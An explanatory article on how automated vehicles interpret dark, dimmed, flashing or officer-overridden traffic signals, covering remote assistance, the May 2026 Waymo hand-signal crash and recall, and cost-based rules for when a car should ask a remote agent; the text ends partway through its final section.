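# Remote operator assistance and fallback behaviour of autonomous vehicles at traffic signals

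## How driverless cars handle traffic signals and get remote help

A driverless car uses an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive it without a human driver. When the car approaches a traffic signal with no lamp lit, it can proceed based on its own assessment of the intersection, ask a remote operator for help, or stop.

Engineers call an unlit traffic signal a dark signal, and the usual cause is a loss of power. Dark signals are awkward because designers cannot keep the car away from them. Every ADS has an operational design domain, which is the set of places and conditions it is intended to drive in, such as certain mapped streets by day or night but never in heavy snow. A company can call its cars in when snow is forecast, but a signal can fail without warning on any street inside the domain while a car is a block away.

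### Passing a working signal

In the common design, the car carries a detailed map of each signal's position, the lanes it governs and the line where traffic must stop. The ADS locates the car on that map and calculates where the lamps should appear in its camera images. Software then examines that patch of the image and labels the signal as red, yellow, green or an arrow. It does this many times a second so that one bad frame does not change the reading.

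The cameras, along with radar or laser sensors on many cars, also track other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and the software predicts where each is heading. The planner, the part of the ADS that chooses the car's next movement, uses the signal's colour, these predictions and the car's own speed to decide whether to go or stop. Even on green, it will hold the car back if a cyclist is still clearing the intersection or a truck on the cross street shows no sign of braking.

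At a yellow light, the planner will normally carry on if the car is too close to the stop line to brake comfortably. A car moving at speed *v* and braking at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which is about 30 metres at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) and a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. At that speed, the car would travel 67 metres in the time it takes to get a five-second reply from a remote operator, so unless the ADS spots the trouble from well back, the car will be braking or stationary by the time anyone answers.

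The map is most useful when the lamps fail. An unlit signal is nearly invisible at night, so a car relying only on its cameras could mistake the intersection for one without a signal. A car with an up-to-date map can treat the missing light as evidence that something is wrong.

### Abnormal signals

Trouble with a signal takes several forms:

- A dark signal shows no light at all.
- A dimmed lamp still works, but dirt, low voltage or glare from a low sun leaves it too faint for the software to label with confidence.
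- A flashing lamp carries its own meaning, and a camera that catches it between flashes sees a dark signal.
- A bus, a tree or a bend in the road can hide a signal that is working perfectly well.
- Two signals can contradict each other, for instance when a road crew sets up a temporary one and leaves the permanent one running.
- A police officer or road worker can overrule the signal by waving traffic through a red.

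A dark signal and a hidden one can look the same to the car, since the camera image shows no light in either case, but they require different behaviour. If the signal is dark, drivers on the cross street have no green either and most of them will slow down, but if it is hidden, they may have a green and be coming through at full speed. A police officer directing traffic is a different problem, because the ADS may read the lamps correctly and still be wrong to obey them. Cars can manage some of this alone. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) lists following a crossing guard's directions among the common situations that the company's ADS can navigate.

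### Remote assistance and remote driving

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance by who performs the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed and reacting to traffic. A remote driver performs some or all of this work in real time. In remote assistance, the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving, while a distant person may suggest a manoeuvre or path, approve or reject one the ADS has proposed, or provide information, such as the identity of an object the software cannot classify.

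"Remote agent" is a general term for the people who give this help. Companies have their own titles for them, such as "TeleGuidance tacticians" at Zoox and "remote assistance specialists" at Aurora.

Waymo describes an example of remote assistance at a construction site. Traffic cones are arranged oddly, and the ADS cannot determine which lane they close. The car sends the question to a remote agent and, once the agent answers, steers itself around the cones.

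Companies differ in how much they let remote agents drive their vehicles. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to driverless-vehicle companies about their remote operations, and seven replied. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that agents at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, cannot drive a truck remotely. Tesla's reply provides the clearest example of remote driving. Its agents may take direct control of a car once every other remedy has failed. They can do so only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

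Koopman questions how clear this boundary is in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that supplying even one additional input can be enough to make a person a driver. Under the levels of automation defined by the standards body SAE, a Level 4 ADS does all the driving within its domain and needs no human to step in, while a Level 2 system needs a human driver to supervise throughout. On Koopman's argument, one could say that a Waymo car drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds when it requests help, then returns to Level 4. The companies reply that their ADS can always reject the advice. Koopman's objection still has some force at traffic signals, because an agent who confirms that a signal is dark and that the car can proceed may well have decided whether it enters the intersection, even without steering it.

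### Stopping at a red light and stopping for safety

Fallback is what a vehicle does when it cannot, or will not, continue as planned. One kind is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the automated driving system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. Pulling over and parking at the kerb is a standard example.

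A car waiting at a red light has also stopped, but the stop is a planned part of its trip. Drivers behind it expect the stop, which ends when the light changes. A car in a minimal risk condition has interrupted its trip and stays put until the ADS finds a way to resume, a remote agent helps, or staff retrieve it. A car that stops in its lane at a dark signal doesn't fit clearly into either category, and people disagree about whether such a stop counts as a minimal risk condition.

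### One request from start to finish

Suppose the car from the opening has slowed for the dark signal. Its software rates the signal as probably dark and plans to treat the intersection as an all-way stop, where each driver stops and then goes in turn. The car sends a confirmation request, a message for a remote agent to check the ADS's reading of a scene or its plan. Several companies that answered Markey withheld operating details as trade secrets, but their replies agree on the outline of what happens next.

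In its reply to Markey, Waymo said that its ADS sends requests in ambiguous situations where more context may help, even when it could confidently go ahead. Motional, another robotaxi developer, described a more cautious sequence for unusual traffic controls in passenger pick-up and drop-off areas. The car comes to a safe stop, then sends its agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan.

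Waymo's system then matches the message with a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request. Tesla's agents watch a queue of help requests, but they can connect only to a car that software assigns them. In Wolf and colleagues' scheme, a remote operator handles one vehicle at a time and a separate fleet manager watches over the rest, because earlier research found that nobody can build a detailed picture of one scene while overseeing a whole fleet. One agent can still serve many cars in turn. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

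A Waymo agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car detects. The agent can also rewind the video, which should help at a signal because footage from a few seconds earlier may show whether the lamp was lit before a bus blocked it from view. Zoox also shows its agents the actions the ADS plans to take, so they can judge the plan as well as the scene.

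Remote agents usually give short answers. Waymo's mostly reply to set questions, and Motional's approve the proposed plan or suggest another path. Waymo gives a median one-way transmission time of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, so a round trip typically takes at most half a second. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds", according to the company's letter, so most of the delay comes from the agent looking, thinking and clicking. The ADS keeps driving or waiting in the meantime. Waymo told Markey that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent replies.

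Before acting on a remote agent's answer, the ADS compares it with what its sensors show at that moment, and it can reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one case that Waymo cited, the car held back from a path an agent had suggested because a cyclist was about to ride across it. Zoox similarly claims that if an agent has been looking at stale video, its car will not act on guidance that conflicts with what is in front of it. These checks work well for physical obstacles, which the car can see for itself. They offer less protection against a wrong answer about the signal, because the car asked for help when it could not read the signal reliably.

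If the advice passes, the car pulls forward, still tracking cross traffic and able to brake. The agent becomes available for other requests, and the company keeps a log of the exchange. If no advice solves the problem, the car stays where it is, and Waymo or Motional can send staff to it.

### Driverless services at the end of 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator of driverless cars in the United States. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October and aimed for 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, which relied on a report by the news site Semafor. In September it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), which used state regulators' data. In November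 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then paused all its freeway driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). For now, its cars drive only on ordinary streets, where they encounter traffic signals.

Tesla's fleet is harder to count. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a tracking site's figure of more than 1,300 vehicles in early December, most of them in Texas and Florida. Yet Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that the Texas register alone listed 1,507 in mid-November, probably because a company can register a car long before it carries riders. Zoox, an Amazon company whose vehicles have no steering wheel, serves the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas and has carried more than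 a million riders. Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) reports that Zoox announced its first paid rides, in Las Vegas, only in August, days after federal regulators allowed commercial service.

Chinese companies operate on a similar scale. Baidu (2026) reported that its Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October and that its cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. The city total appears to include places where it is still testing, such as London. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to the business site Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), which did not break the figure down by vehicle type.

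Remote help is routine at this scale. Hubbard counted 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo cars in California in the third quarter, about one for every 200 miles driven and an average of slightly more than one a minute across the state. A company can hire enough staff for a steady load like that, but it is much harder to staff for a request surge, when many vehicles meet the same problem at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Both the steady load and surges belong in a company's safety case, the structured, evidence-based argument that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

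## Working out what controls the intersection

Before a driverless car can decide whether to go, its ADS has to work out who or what controls the intersection. This is usually the signal, but it may be a police officer, a stop sign or, where there are none of these, a general rule about who gives way.

### The order of authority

Germany's road traffic regulations, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, give the clearest order of precedence. A police officer's directions override everything else, a working signal overrides priority signs, and signs override the general rules, chiefly the rule that drivers give way to traffic from the right. California's Vehicle Code sets much the same order across separate provisions, which require drivers to obey a signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise.

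Under the German regulations, drivers keep their duty of care while an officer directs traffic, so a car that an officer waves through a red light must still brake for a cyclist who missed the gesture.

People work through this list without noticing, but an ADS needs it as an explicit procedure. The hard part is moving from one level to the next. The ADS can follow the signal only if no officer is overruling it, and can apply the rule for dark signals only if the signal has really failed. In both cases, it must infer that something is absent solely because its sensors have not detected it. A bus can block the view of a working signal or an officer, and the car may then follow a rule that nobody else at the intersection is following.

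### Rules for dark and flashing signals

A driver who reaches a dark signal in California must stop, and may proceed when it is safe. If two drivers enter from different streets at the same time, the one on the left gives way. All-way stops of this kind are common in the United States, but other countries have different rules.

| Place | Dark signal | Flashing red | Flashing yellow or amber |
|---|---|---|---|
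| California | Stop, then go when safe | Stop, then go as at a stop sign | Go on with caution |
| Texas | Stop as at a stop sign, if no signal head shows a light | Stop, then go as at a stop sign | Go on with caution |
| Great Britain | Treat as an unmarked junction and take great care | Stop and stay stopped, for example at a level crossing or fire station | At a pelican crossing, give way to anyone still crossing |
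| Germany | Follow the priority signs or, if there are none, give way to the right | Stop and wait at a level crossing | Warning of a hazard |

A company therefore cannot apply the California rule to cars it operates abroad. At a dark signal in Munich, a car following that rule on a side street would stop, wait for its turn and pull out. It would assume that the driver on the main road will stop too, but that driver has a priority sign and would keep going.

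Flashing signals can cause the same error inside California. Engineers sometimes set a signal to flash red for the side street and yellow for the main road. A car facing the flashing red must stop and then give way, because traffic on the main road does not have to stop. If the ADS misclassifies the flashing red as a dark signal, it will predict that all other traffic will stop too.

The Texas stop rule applies only when no signal head (the housing that holds a set of lamps) shows a light. Many approaches have two or more heads, so the ADS has to check them all before treating the signal as dark.

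Drivers may not follow the law even where it is clear. At night, some go straight through a dark signal because they don't notice it. So a car with the legal right to go next still has to watch the cross street.

### Why "no lit lamp" is ambiguous

Besides a hidden signal, several other situations can leave a camera with the same blank patch of image as a dark one.

A working signal can appear dark for a fraction of a second. Many LED lamps pulse with the mains supply, 100 or 120 times a second, so a camera with a very short exposure can catch a bright lamp between pulses. A flashing signal has longer gaps. The American federal standard for signals requires 50 to 60 flashes a minute, with the lamp lit for at least half of each cycle, so the lamp can be off for up to 0.6 seconds. A car moving at 30 miles per hour covers 8 metres in that time. If the automated driving system watches an unobstructed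 lamp for a second and a half, it will see a flash.

More frames will not help with signals that are supposed to be unlit. A pedestrian hybrid beacon over a crossing stays dark until somebody presses the button, and drivers should proceed while it is dark. Signals that meter traffic onto a freeway are dark for much of the day. Texas exempts both from its rule that drivers must stop at unlit signals. Road crews also cover new signals with hoods until the signals go into service. The ADS can tell these cases apart only if its map records each signal's type and whether it is in service.

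If the map is out of date because a crew has moved the signal, or if the car's estimate of its own position is slightly off, the software will look in the wrong place, such as at the sky or the side of a building, and correctly find no light there.

The surroundings of a signal often give better evidence of its state than another look at the signal itself. If every driver on the cross street slows and takes turns, the signal is probably dark. If they drive through steadily for half a minute and then queue at an empty intersection, the signal is very likely working. The pedestrian signals, the street lights and the last signal the car passed also help. None of this evidence is conclusive, and at three in the morning there may be no cross traffic to watch.

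### Comparing the two errors

If the ADS mistakes a working red signal for a dark one, the car stops, waits for what it takes to be its turn and pulls out in front of drivers who have a green light. At 40 miles per hour those drivers cover about 18 metres a second, so a car that needs four seconds to cross must see at least 70 metres up the cross street. Parked vans or a bend can easily block that view.

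The opposite error is to treat a dark signal as a permanent red. The light never turns green, so the car could wait indefinitely. A stationary car is unlikely to run into anyone, but drivers behind have to steer around it, and an ambulance may have to as well. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of public reports of driverless cars that stopped in bad places or misread people, includes a power cut in which stationary cars forced other drivers to swerve.

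How certain the ADS should be that a signal is dark before it enters depends on the harm each possible mistake would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the signal is dark, *A* the expected harm of entering against a working red, and *B* the expected harm of waiting at a dark signal. Entering does less harm on average when (1 − *p*)*A* < *pB*, or equivalently when *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*). If entering wrongly is 100 times as harmful as waiting wrongly, *p* should be above about 99%. Nobody has a reliable figure for the ratio of *A* to *B*, and it falls as the queue behind the car lengthens, because *B* grows.

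An older proposal is to assume that a missing light is red, without doing the calculation. The rule is short, easy to test and errs towards stopping. On an ordinary day it is also usually reasonable, since most unseen signals are working ones that the car has failed to detect. The assumption fails in a power cut, which undermines the step from "no light" to "red" without giving any reason to think that the light is green. In their templates for safety arguments about machine learning systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use the term "undercutting defeater" for this kind of reason, which casts doubt on a claim without proving the opposite. The assumption works as a starting point for a car approaching the stop line, provided that later evidence can overturn it.

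### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much that evidence can change the answer. In an example with invented numbers, one signal in 10,000 is out, and the car fails to see a working signal once in every 1,000 approaches. It never sees a light on a signal that is out.

Over 10 million approaches, the car meets 1,000 dark signals and sees no light on any of them. It meets 9,999,000 working signals and misses 9,999 of those. So it reports "no light" 10,999 times, and the signal is really dark in 1,000 of them, or about 9%. The general formula is

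P(dark, given no light seen) = *d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*m*)

where *d* is the share of signals that are out and *m* is the chance of missing a working one. With *m* held at 1 in 1,000, the answer depends heavily on *d*:

| Share of signals out | Chance that an unseen signal is dark |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |

The camera image is the same in every row. A car that treated every unseen signal as dark would be wrong ten times out of eleven on an ordinary day, but once in a thousand times in a district where half the signals have failed. With the 99% threshold above, the car should enter only in the last case.

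This is a strong reason to send cars data about power cuts, which Waymo began doing after the San Francisco blackout. Utilities know which circuits have lost power, but some signals stay lit on batteries, and the data may lag behind repairs. A car that sees a lit signal can follow it even if the data is out of date, so outdated data is dangerous only at the rare approach where power has returned and the car fails to see the light.

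The example also shows why one camera is not enough. If a second camera missed working signals just as rarely and independently of the first, both would miss the same signal only once in a million approaches, and the 9% in the top row would become 99%. But two cameras on one roof tend to fail together, because a passing bus or low sun can block the view of both. If even one in ten of the first camera's misses also affects the second, the figure is only 50%.

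The miss rate *m* also varies with conditions. A car driving west into a setting sun might miss one working signal in 20. At that rate, the chance that an unseen signal is dark would be 0.2% on an ordinary day and about 95% when half the district's signals are out. An ADS that uses its average miss rate in such glare will be far too confident that the signal has failed.

### What recognition results show

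Most published work on signal recognition scores software on single images, but the more relevant measure for a car is the chance of missing a signal throughout a whole approach. Good image scores do not guarantee that this chance is low, because glare that spoils one frame usually spoils the next 29 as well. Software that fails on one frame in 20 can therefore fail on 30 frames in a row, which would almost never happen if misses were independent.

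Unlit signals are also scarce in the data. The test images in the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset, a public test since 2017, contain 13,486 labelled signals, of which only 442, about 3%, are off. The images are consecutive video frames, so those 442 labels must represent far fewer separate signals. Tandon and colleagues point out more generally that rare road scenes are thinly represented in training data. A company with thousands of cars can collect many more examples than an academic team, but its cars also rarely encounter dark signals except during a blackout, which can produce hundreds of examples in one evening.

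Dim lamps also cause problems. In May 2026, a driver in Dallas filmed a Waymo car entering the intersection of Irving Boulevard and Inwood Road on red and crossing through moving traffic. Nobody was hurt. The person who posted the video on 9 May wrote that the car had kept creeping forward before it went, according to Dallas Express' *Waymo Self-Driving Car Red Light Violation Caught On Camera In Dallas* (2026). A witness interviewed for FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* thought the car did not know what to do.

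Waymo told the station that the light was "heavily dimmed" when viewed from the car's lane, and that it was working on the problem. The dimming explains why the light was hard to read, but not how the software interpreted it. The software may have classified the signal as dark, mistaken it for another colour, or relied on a different signal, and each possibility would need a different fix.

The two outlets also disagree about the lane. FOX 4 put the car in the right-turn lane, while Dallas Express put it in the right-hand of the left-turn lanes, which seems to fit better with a car that crossed traffic. The lane matters because hoods and lenses aim a signal's light at particular lanes, so a lamp can be bright in one lane and faint in the next. A second camera on the same roof would have had almost the same angle on the faint lamp. Another signal head across the road, or the sight of cross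 traffic moving freely, would have been a better check.

### The crash of 8 May 2026

Around the time of the Dallas incident, another Waymo car crashed at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that on 8 May the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and was in a collision with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

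A crash report that Waymo filed in May appears to describe the same event. The public copy, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), omits the day and the street names, but the month and the circumstances match. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo with no driver aboard stopped at the intersection, waited for cross traffic to clear and went in. An officer had directed a passenger car to enter from another direction, and the two collided as the Waymo slowed to yield. The Waymo was moving at 8 miles per hour. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing.

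The crash report mentions that officers were directing traffic, but omits that one of them had told the Waymo to stop and that the car had lost sight of that officer. It therefore appears to describe a car that stopped, waited for a gap and misjudged it, rather than one that abandoned a valid instruction. Counts of hand-signal failures based on such reports will probably miss some.

Waymo issued recall 26E087 because the affected cars might not stay stopped after first stopping for a police hand signal, according to Reuters' *Waymo procède au rappel de plus de 4 000 véhicules*. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. No car had to visit a workshop. The fault affected software older than an update of 17 September, as reported in 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026).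 Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The fix therefore reached the first cars about four months after the crash and the last ones after about six.

Waymo linked only one collision to the fault, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Collisions are a poor measure of how often the fault occurred, because a car can disobey an officer many times without hitting anything. The Texas Tribune (2026) wrote in March that driverless cars in Austin had ignored police officers, and FOX 4 reported similar complaints from the city's police. These brief accounts do not distinguish cars that never recognised a gesture from cars that obeyed it and then moved too soon.

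### How long an instruction should last

In the May crash, the ADS interpreted the gesture correctly and failed afterwards. Tandon and colleagues argue that today's cars struggle to recognise human authority at all, but that claim is too broad for this case.

Most tracking software already handles people who pass out of view. If a pedestrian walks behind a van, the ADS keeps estimating the pedestrian's position and predicts that they will come out at the other end. It needs to retain an officer's instruction in the same way, but for longer. The ADS can store the instruction as a fact about the intersection, along with who gave it, when, which lane it applied to, and whether it was stop or go. If a truck then passes in front of the officer, the estimate of the officer's position becomes less certain, but the order to stop stays in force.

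A car cannot reliably infer an officer's instruction from how the intersection looks. At an all-way stop, a car that has stopped and finds the way clear may go. When an officer is directing traffic, a clear intersection may mean that the officer has emptied it to let another stream through, which seems to be what happened in May. A car that discards the officer's instruction falls back to a lower level in the order of authority and treats the empty road as permission to go.

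Under German law, an officer who stretches out an arm across a driver's path is ordering that driver to stop. The order lasts as long as the officer keeps the same stance, even if the officer doesn't repeat the gesture. On this approach, a driver who loses sight of the officer keeps waiting, because only a change in what the officer does ends the order.

If a timer ended the instruction, the car could move off while the officer was still holding it. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that officers hold a stream of traffic for 40 seconds on average, and that the chance of release is the same in every second. The probability that the order is still in force after *t* seconds without a view of the officer is then e^(−*t*/40). After 5 seconds, about the time a few cars take to pass, it is 88%. After a minute it is still 22%, which is the chance that a car moving off then would be disobeying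 the officer. Even if the hold has ended, the officer may have released a different lane.

It would be safer to let an instruction lapse only when there is positive evidence that it is over:

- The same officer, or a colleague who has taken over, waves the car on.
- The officer has visibly left the road, nobody has taken over, and the signal is working normally again.
- The police have reopened the intersection and told the company so.

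A car that waits for an officer to wave it through will wait forever if the officer walks away while a bus is blocking the car's view. This is the same error as treating a dark signal as permanently red. A timer is useful here, as long as it prompts the car to ask for help and does not allow it to proceed.

Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. American drivers must stop for a bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo admitted that its cars would sometimes stop for a bus, then move off while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. The cause may have been different, but again the cars stopped correctly and did not stay stopped. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus fix had failed, and The Straits Times reported that most of the violations came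 after Waymo said the fix was in place. This is a reason not to assume that the hand-signal update has worked.

An older case shows how hard it can be to judge such movements from outside. In 2022 police in San Francisco pulled over a driverless car with its headlights off. As an officer walked away from it, the car drove forward a short distance and stopped again with its hazard lights flashing. Tandon and colleagues count this as a failure. Cruise, which operated the car, said at the time that the car had moved to a safer place to stop, as intended. The car may have behaved as intended and still have failed, since an officer who has just stopped a car expects it to stay there unless told otherwise.

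### Telling an officer from a bystander

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if someone other than a police officer waves it through a red light. A passer-by who directs traffic to clear a jam may be helping, but has no legal power to overrule a signal.

Tandon and colleagues note that human drivers look for uniforms, gestures, flashing lights and barricades. Drivers also make eye contact. Any of these cues can mislead on its own. Builders and delivery riders wear bright jackets, officers sometimes cover their uniforms with raincoats, and a parked patrol car may have nothing to do with the traffic. A combination of cues is much harder to mistake. If a person in uniform stands in the middle of the intersection, faces one stream of traffic at a time and drivers obey, that person is almost certainly in charge. Other drivers' obedience is probably the most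 useful clue for an ADS, which already tracks every nearby vehicle and can measure how they respond.

How much evidence the ADS needs depends on the gesture. If somebody holds up a palm, the car can stop without identifying them, because a needless stop usually delays it by only a few seconds. A prankster could abuse this, but anyone can already stop a driverless car by standing in front of it. Misjudging a wave to proceed against a red light is far more dangerous, so the ADS should require strong evidence that the person has authority, that the gesture is meant for its own lane, and that cross traffic has stopped.

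That last check would also catch a common mistake, where an officer beckons the driver in the next lane and the ADS treats the gesture as directed at its own vehicle. If the person looks official but the gesture is unclear, or the gesture is clear but the person's authority is not, the car can hold its position and ask a remote agent.

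## Deciding when to ask a person

A car may contact a remote agent for several reasons, such as an unclear gesture from a police officer. It helps to separate these reasons because they differ in what would make the request unnecessary.

### Three triggers

Sometimes the ADS cannot proceed because every path it finds is blocked or would require it to break a rule it may not break on its own, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry. Interiano gives an unusual road closure as an example for Aurora's trucks. Requests for help in these situations should become rarer as the software improves. Motional told Markey that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These percentages don't show how far the total number of interactions fell.

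At other times the ADS has a workable plan but is unsure of it. It may rate a signal as 97% likely to be dark, leaving a 3% chance of driving into cross traffic that has a green light. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure.

A company can also require a person to check certain decisions, even when the car is confident. May Mobility, another company that replied to Markey, has its agents approve any plan that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Better cameras and software reduce the requests made because the car is unsure, but mandatory checks continue until the company drops the requirement.

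It is unclear whether a fixed rule or low confidence triggers Waymo's cars to request human confirmation at dark signals. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company programs them to request a confirmation check there, which sounds mandatory. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post about the San Francisco blackout, says only that a car "may occasionally" request one. In a January filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) added that its cars can confidently recognise inactive signals in most contexts. These accounts would be consistent with either a mandatory check for certain kinds of dark signal or a very high confidence threshold.

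### When an answer is worth the wait

Asking can prevent an error, but it takes time. Let *e*₁ be the probability of a harmful error if the car acts on its own reading, and *e*₂ the probability if it waits for an agent's answer. Let *H* be the harm of an error, *w* the cost of each second of waiting and *t* the wait in seconds. Acting alone has an expected cost of *e*₁*H*, while asking costs *e*₂*H* + *wt*. The car should therefore ask when

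(*e*₁ − *e*₂)*H* > *wt*

The left side is the harm the agent's help is expected to prevent, and the right side is the loss caused by the delay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car alone would be wrong once in 10,000 times and with help once in 50,000. Set *H* at 10,000 and *w* at 0.02, which makes one error as bad as nearly six days of waiting. Help then prevents an expected harm of 0.00008 × 10,000 = 0.8. Dividing by 0.02 gives 40 seconds, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer comes sooner than that. The limit changes quickly with the car's own error rate:

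| Error rate without help | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 seconds |
| 1 in 25,000 | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 50,000 | None |

*t* should include only the delay that the request adds. If the car has to stop and let two other drivers go first anyway, an answer that arrives while it waits adds no delay.

The rule also weights every second of waiting equally, although a queue builds up behind a stationary car. If *w* rises in proportion to the time already spent waiting, the total penalty rises with the square of the wait. Nine waits of 4 seconds and one of 64 average 10 seconds, but their total penalty is about four times that of ten waits of 10 seconds. The worst-case response time therefore matters more here than the average, but Waymo gave Markey only the average.

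### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Statisticians have studied a similar choice since 1970. They call it the reject option, and it lets a classifier decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the standard solution, Chow's rule, for two classes, with a penalty of *c* for declining and 1 for an error. The classifier answers if one class has a probability above 1 − *c*, and otherwise declines. If *c* is 0.2, that probability must be above 80%.

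The asking rule has the same form when rearranged as *e*₁ > *e*₂ + *wt*/*H*, with the right-hand side in place of *c*. For a five-second wait in the example, the right-hand side is 0.00003, so the car should act alone only if it is at least 99.997% sure.

A fixed *c* implies that the person is equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that a system should also consider where the person is weak. In their example, software is poor at detecting a type of melanoma, but the doctor is even worse, so the software should decide even when its confidence is low. The same problem arises at traffic signals when low sun hides a lamp from the car's cameras. It may also hide the lamp from the remote agent, who is watching video from those cameras, in which case asking helps little.

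Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that a system minimises errors by deferring whenever its own expected error exceeds the expert's. Their framework can also include a penalty for each query, which makes it very similar to the asking rule. They point out that an expert may have information the software lacks. For instance, an agent might know that the utility has reported a power cut, although sending that report straight to the car would be quicker.

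A recent experiment supports predicting whether help will work. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained software on 134 simulated exploration runs to estimate how well a robot would manage alone and how useful a person's guidance would be. Twenty people then supervised a real robot outdoors while also checking its object labels. A fixed rule, which called for help when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10, produced 17 alerts per ten-minute session. The trained software produced about 11, and 63% of them led to useful help, compared with 47% under the fixed rule. The robot also covered 14% more ground with the trained software.

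Each participant supervised only one robot, though, so no robot had to wait while its supervisor helped another. Bad guidance also mostly just delayed the robot, whereas at an intersection it could cause a crash.

### When other cars ask too

The wait *t* depends on how many other cars have requests pending. If an agent is free, it might be five seconds. If 20 requests are ahead and a single agent answers one every 10 seconds, it is more than three minutes. Engineers who tune a threshold on a small fleet, where an agent is always free, may never see a wait of more than 40 seconds. With the same threshold, a large fleet can keep sending requests long after they stop being worthwhile. Waits can also grow quickly, as they did in the backlog of December 2025.

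Even a car with access to its own expected wait can request help too often, because its request delays others. Suppose its expected wait is 30 seconds, within the 40-second limit, and its request will occupy the only agent for 10 seconds. If five more cars are about to join the queue, each will wait 10 seconds longer. The request then accounts for 80 seconds of waiting in total, twice what it is worth.

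Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derived the best policy for a queue of this kind. They modelled a language model that can answer questions itself or defer them to human experts. It should defer when the expected loss from its own error exceeds the marginal loss from deferral, which includes the congestion that one more question causes. So as the queue grows, the language model should answer more of the doubtful questions itself. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, reached a similar conclusion about social media posts. They found fixed thresholds inefficient when the numbers of posts and reviewers vary, and proposed weighing the benefit of each review against the number of similar posts already waiting.

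Neither model includes road traffic, where a car waiting for an answer can block a car behind it that has already received one. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the experts are always right. Both simplifications make asking a person look better than it would be on a congested street.

Asking a person is also less useful during a power cut, because a signal the car cannot see is then much more likely to be dark. A car that knows about the outage therefore needs agents less at the time when they become hard to reach. Waymo told the regulator that marking blackout regions for its cars now reduces requests about dark signals.

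### Asking a question that a person can answer

Tandon and colleagues argue that engineers must formalise remote guidance so that a car can interpret it without ambiguity. That starts with the question the car asks the operator. Waymo's example, asking which lane the cones close, is a good question because it concerns one observable fact.

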